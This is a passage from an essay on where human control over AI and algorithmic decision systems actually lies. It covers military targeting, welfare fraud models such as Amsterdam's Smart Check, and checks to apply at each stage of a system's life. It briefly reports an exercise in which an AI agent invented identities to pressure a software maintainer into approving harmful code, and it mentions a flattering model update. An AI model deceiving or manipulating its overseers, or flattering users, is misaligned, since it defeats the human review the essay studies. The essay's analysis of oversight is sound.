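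| School in Minab | Operation: upkeep of target records | Operation: approval of the strike | Epistemic access | Commanders could refuse until launch |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Training and contract terms | Operation: military staff used the model | Epistemic access to how training had shaped it | The Pentagon could withdraw it over months, and Anthropic could not |
| Uber driver accounts | Design of the fraud flags | Operation: staff in Kraków reviewed them | Unclear, because Uber could not prove a real review | Uber could restore accounts, but drivers waited years for a ruling |
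| GPT-4o's flattering update | Decision to release | Testing: experts tried the model | Causal power to block the release | OpenAI reversed it within days |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Decision to publish the weights | Decommissioning: Runway deleted its copy | Causal power over other copies | Nobody could recall it |
| AccComp's accounting program | Operation: years without practice | Operation: accountants sent off reports | Epistemic access, because they had lost the skill | The firm could switch it off but needed about two years to rebuild skills |

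### The pattern and the exceptions

In six of the eleven rows, the decisive choice came at an earlier stage of the system's life than the visible check. In the cybersecurity tests, Minab and AccComp, the choice and the check belong to the same stage, but the choice still came first. "Early" therefore has to mean earlier than the decision under review. For example, the people who failed to correct the school's record were doing routine upkeep rather than design.

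Reviewers lacked knowledge in seven of the table's rows, more often than they lacked anything else. No row lists fitting intentions as missing, although targets for debt notices distorted the work of the Robodebt staff. Motives leave fewer traces than a missing file or a heavy workload, so the table probably understates how often they matter.

These cases are a poor guide to how often late checks fail. Journalists, courts and researchers examined most of them because something had gone wrong, and the news rarely covers errors that reviewers catch.

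One late check clearly worked in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, where a software maintainer refused the harmful code even though the AI agent had invented identities to press for its approval. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, concludes from the episode that approvers need independent context, not just the agent's own account of the proposed action. The maintainer could judge the code itself, while the commander who approved the strike on Minab apparently had nothing comparable to examine.

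OpenAI's reversal of the flattering update is also a success for late control, but it depended on the company's earlier choices to host the model itself and keep the previous version.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on a final check has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier choices fix which cases a reviewer sees, what the reviewer can do about them, and most of what the reviewer knows.
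2. The reviewer can change a result only with those options, that knowledge and the time available.
3. Controlling a system means being able to start, constrain, change or stop what it does, including what it does in cases no reviewer sees.
4. A person who only reviews individual outputs therefore does not control the system.

The word "most" in the first premise is necessary because some reviewers have knowledge of their own, as the maintainer did. A caseworker, for example, may know that a local day care has closed. Late review works better when reviewers have more of this knowledge and more time to use it.

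People sometimes go beyond the options their job gives them. The officers who used Lavender talked to a journalist, and a caseworker can complain to an ombudsman or refuse to do the work. Such acts sometimes change a system, but if staff must go outside their role to correct it, the organisation has not given them control over it.

A stronger challenge is that a reviewer who must approve every output could reject them all, which would constrain the system as effectively as switching it off. This power makes a veto over a weapon worth having, but it does not help a university applicant whose file scored below the threshold and never reached the committee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so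 remains hungry. By this standard, a veto is only part of control, because it can prevent a bad result without producing a good one.

The heart-sound trial fits the argument worst, because no earlier choice had made the right answer unavailable to the physicians. The accuracy figure in their instructions may have influenced them more than what they heard, but a better-informed reviewer might still have deferred to the system. So reviewers can fail even when people at earlier stages have given them what they need to judge correctly.

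### When more human involvement makes results worse

Adding people can slow a system down and lower its accuracy. In the experiments on reviewers, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each output as the strongest and slowest form of human control, which degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervising the system's overall results is more practical at high volume, but it reveals harm to individuals late.

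Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and deployers then usually appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. This is a good objection to adding reviewers, though the argument above does not recommend adding them. As an alternative, they describe a system that proposes a set of answers with a chosen minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks this made the person and system together more accurate. It also lets the reviewer concentrate on doubtful cases, but when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, its worst errors will go through without review.

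Early control also has drawbacks. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and a city can spend years testing a program it never adopts. If a system would save lives, each month of testing may lead to deaths the system would have prevented. There is no general rule for how long a test should last, but someone should openly weigh the likely harm from delay against the likely harm from error, and write both down.

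### When many people share control

When designers, managers, suppliers and reviewers share control, each can blame the others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters such as Chernobyl, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous medicine. The nurse who was supposed to check the advice gets the blame, while the chatbot's supplier disclaims responsibility for downstream harm. Spreading control over more stages could make this problem worse.

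Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that everyone who had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk is responsible for it, so adding a second person does not halve the first one's duty. This is sensible as ethics, but a family would still not know whom to call. Each important decision also needs one named person with the authority to refuse it, and someone must be responsible for communication between organisations, which failed between Anthropic and Irregular.

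Naming a responsible person without giving them the power to refuse would only create a scapegoat, as in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Outside supervisors can fail in a similar way. Amnesty International says supervision of the Dutch childcare model was weak partly because it was divided among several bodies, and partly because there was no binding human rights oversight.

### What Amsterdam learned only from live use

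Early control happens when people know least about a system, which is the most serious problem Collingridge's dilemma raises for the case for it. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, would still put most of the effort into early control. He considers late intervention too slow and inconsistent, and wants designers to build experienced people's judgment into the model. For example, if responders can tell which white van is suspicious from how and where it is being driven, the model should use those cues too.

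Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the project from its start in 2019. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and consulted outside experts.

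In the first test, in 2022, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team gave some training examples more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared. But when the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city official in charge of social affairs ended the project that November.

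Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model with the city's help and found part of the explanation in the training data. More than half of the training examples had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off score of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could have raised it, but this would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

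The tests also depended on how the city chose to measure fairness, which data alone could not settle. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it looked unfair to the non-Dutch. But 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch ones, so by that measure it was unfair to the Dutch. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups really differ in how often their applications need investigation, improving one of these measures makes the other worse.

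Careful design and testing missed a fault that live use revealed within months, which counts heavily against Santoro's preference for settling things in advance. Some faults are easier to foresee. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have found the gender and racial bias in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model before it was introduced by examining the categories it used. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias. In the childcare scandal, four Dutch advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble.

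Keeping early commitments small and easy to reverse is the best response to Collingridge's dilemma for faults that nobody can foresee. Amsterdam limited its trial, measured the results and had an official willing to stop it. The trial was not harmless, because people flagged by the model faced real investigations, but far fewer people were flagged than would have been under full adoption.

### Whose control

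A few officials can control a system well and still use it in ways the public would reject. Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to who holds it, so one group may be in control of a situation when another has lost control of it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the debate for centring on the operator, and asks whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. Crick includes the same concern in his three tests for human involvement, which are controllability, authority and contestability.

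The objection is correct, since the argument above does not show that the people with early control are the right ones to have it. In Amsterdam, a 15-member council of welfare recipients and their advocates got the city to drop age and some other variables from the model. In March 2022 the welfare council asked the city to end the project, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors about the trial only in the month it was due to begin.

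Public control requires someone outside the organisation with the power to stop a system. A Dutch court used that power in February 2020, when it struck down the law behind SyRI, a welfare surveillance system, for violating the right to private and family life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that observers hailed it as the first ruling anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds. But courts usually act after a system is in use, so elected bodies have to act sooner.

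Giving the welfare recipients a veto would be harder to justify. The manager of Amsterdam's trial doubted that they would have approved any version. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. A member of the recipients' council replied that they had always called the old process discriminatory. Anyone with the power to refuse a system should therefore have to compare it with what will be used instead, and somebody should be responsible for improving the alternative too.

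### Checks at each stage

A claim of human control means little unless an outsider can test it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls on organisations to replace general claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of the reviewer's power. The requirements below extend this idea to the other stages.

| Stage | Who may refuse | On what information | In what time | With what fallback |
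|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An elected body or board outside the project | The purpose, the reason for each input, the worst result for one person, and simpler alternatives | Before development begins | The existing process, with its known faults corrected |
| Training and testing | A tester who does not report to the project's manager | Results on realistic cases, using measures chosen beforehand | Long enough to repeat the tests after every change | An earlier version, or a new design |
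| Decision to release | A named executive who must answer the tester's objections in writing | Test results, the reviewers' measured catch rate and a plan for withdrawal | Before any step that nobody can reverse | A limited trial alongside the old process |
| Operation, including updates | The reviewer for one case, and a named manager or regulator for the whole system | The reason for an output, a source independent of the system, and running totals of errors | Before the output affects anyone | A simpler process that staff have rehearsed |
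| Decommissioning | A named official who can delay the shutdown or keep records open | Dependent work, stored scores and unresolved complaints | Before access ends, and for as long as people can bring claims | Saved logs, a preserved version and staff who can do the work |

An outsider can ask for dated evidence of each item. A record of somebody refusing, and of what happened next, is better evidence than an organisation chart. If nobody has ever refused anything, the systems may all have been good, or people may not be able to refuse in practice.

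*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, shows how little a description can establish. It lists three steps at which employees would examine a flagged application and states that "there is meaningful human intervention before a decision is made", but gives no figures on how often employees disagreed with the model. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still presents the system as fairer and more effective than caseworkers, although the trial had contradicted this.

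Privacy law does not have to prevent better checks. Amsterdam could not hand over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests for the city to run on its own data, and the city returned only the totals. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with the power to inspect the records could remove most of that weakness.

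An organisation that passes every check may still be using AI for something it shouldn't. Manheim and Homewood propose a five-level scale for how well an organisation supervises its AI. At the lowest level, teams have not defined the risks and their controls give false assurance. At the highest, they publish their risks and safeguards before any use, even internal, and keep watching for new risks. Manheim and Homewood also accept that better supervision cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular system, so someone at the design stage needs the authority to reject the system entirely.

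### A hypothetical fraud model from proposal to retirement

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Caseworkers pick 800 for investigation, and 320 of these contain a serious error. The benefits department proposes a model that would pick 600 applications and find 300 errors. The city would find 20 fewer errors but investigate 180 fewer blameless families.

The elected council decides whether development may begin. Before deciding, it publishes the department's reason for every input and hears a panel of benefit recipients, whose objections it must answer in writing. The panel asks whether a clearer form would prevent many of the errors, so the department has to try that first. The council also asks what would happen to a family missing a €50 receipt. The family would owe the whole year's benefit, so the council limits recovery to the amount overpaid.

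An independent auditor then tests the model on a random sample of past applications, which experienced staff have examined in full without any consequences for the applicants. Records of old investigations would not be enough, because they cover only people someone already suspected. The auditor and the council choose the fairness measure before seeing the results. If the model fails, the department can change it and repeat the test on a fresh sample, while caseworkers keep working as before.

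If the model passes, the city uses it for half of the new applications, chosen at random, and caseworkers select from the other half. After three months, the model would have picked about 75 applications and the caseworkers 100, too few to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 40%. After a year, the totals would be about 300 and 400, which would probably be enough. Amsterdam could not make this kind of comparison, according to Lighthouse Reports, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during its trial.

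Fairness would still be uncertain. About 150 of the model's 300 selections would be wrong. If equal numbers of men and women applied and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly picked, the wrong selections would include roughly 82 women and 68 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The city should say publicly that fairness is uncertain and keep measuring. The auditor can end the trial early if a much larger gap appears.

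Once the model is in full use, applicants keep receiving payments while the city checks them, so a slow investigation costs the city money instead of leaving a family without any. An investigator first examines the file without knowing whether the model or a random draw selected it. After recording an initial judgment, the investigator sees the reason for the selection and may ask only for documents relevant to that reason. Recording a judgment first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, so the auditor also plants files with known answers to test whether it helps here.

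Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision by multiplying the share of cases it covers, the share of errors it detects and the share of those it corrects. If investigators examine all 600 selected applications, recognise 70% of the wrong selections at first look, and close 90% of those cases within ten working days, the result is 63% (1 × 0.7 × 0.9). Of 300 wrongly selected families, 189 would be cleared within two weeks and 111 would wait longer. The department publishes this figure every quarter. The figure does not measure errors in the 9,400 applications that the model did not select, which is another reason to include randomly chosen applications in the checks.

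The auditor may suspend the model without the department's consent if more than 60% of its selections over six months are wrong. The limit is 60% because that was the caseworkers' own error rate. Any change to the model's weights or cut-off counts as a new release and needs a new test. Caseworkers select applications without the model for one week each quarter to practise for a shutdown.

Six years later, a new law changes who qualifies for housing benefit, and new cases no longer resemble the old ones. The department announces a shutdown date and returns selection to the caseworkers. Staff search the files for the model's scores and warning marks and exclude them from future decisions. The department keeps the logs and the final version in a locked archive for as long as applicants can bring claims. The city writes to people whose cases it mishandled and corrects the public register to show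 how the model performed and why it was withdrawn.

An outsider could test the shutdown two years later by asking why the model selected a particular family in its last month of use. The city would pass if a named official could find the answer and still had the authority to correct the family's file.
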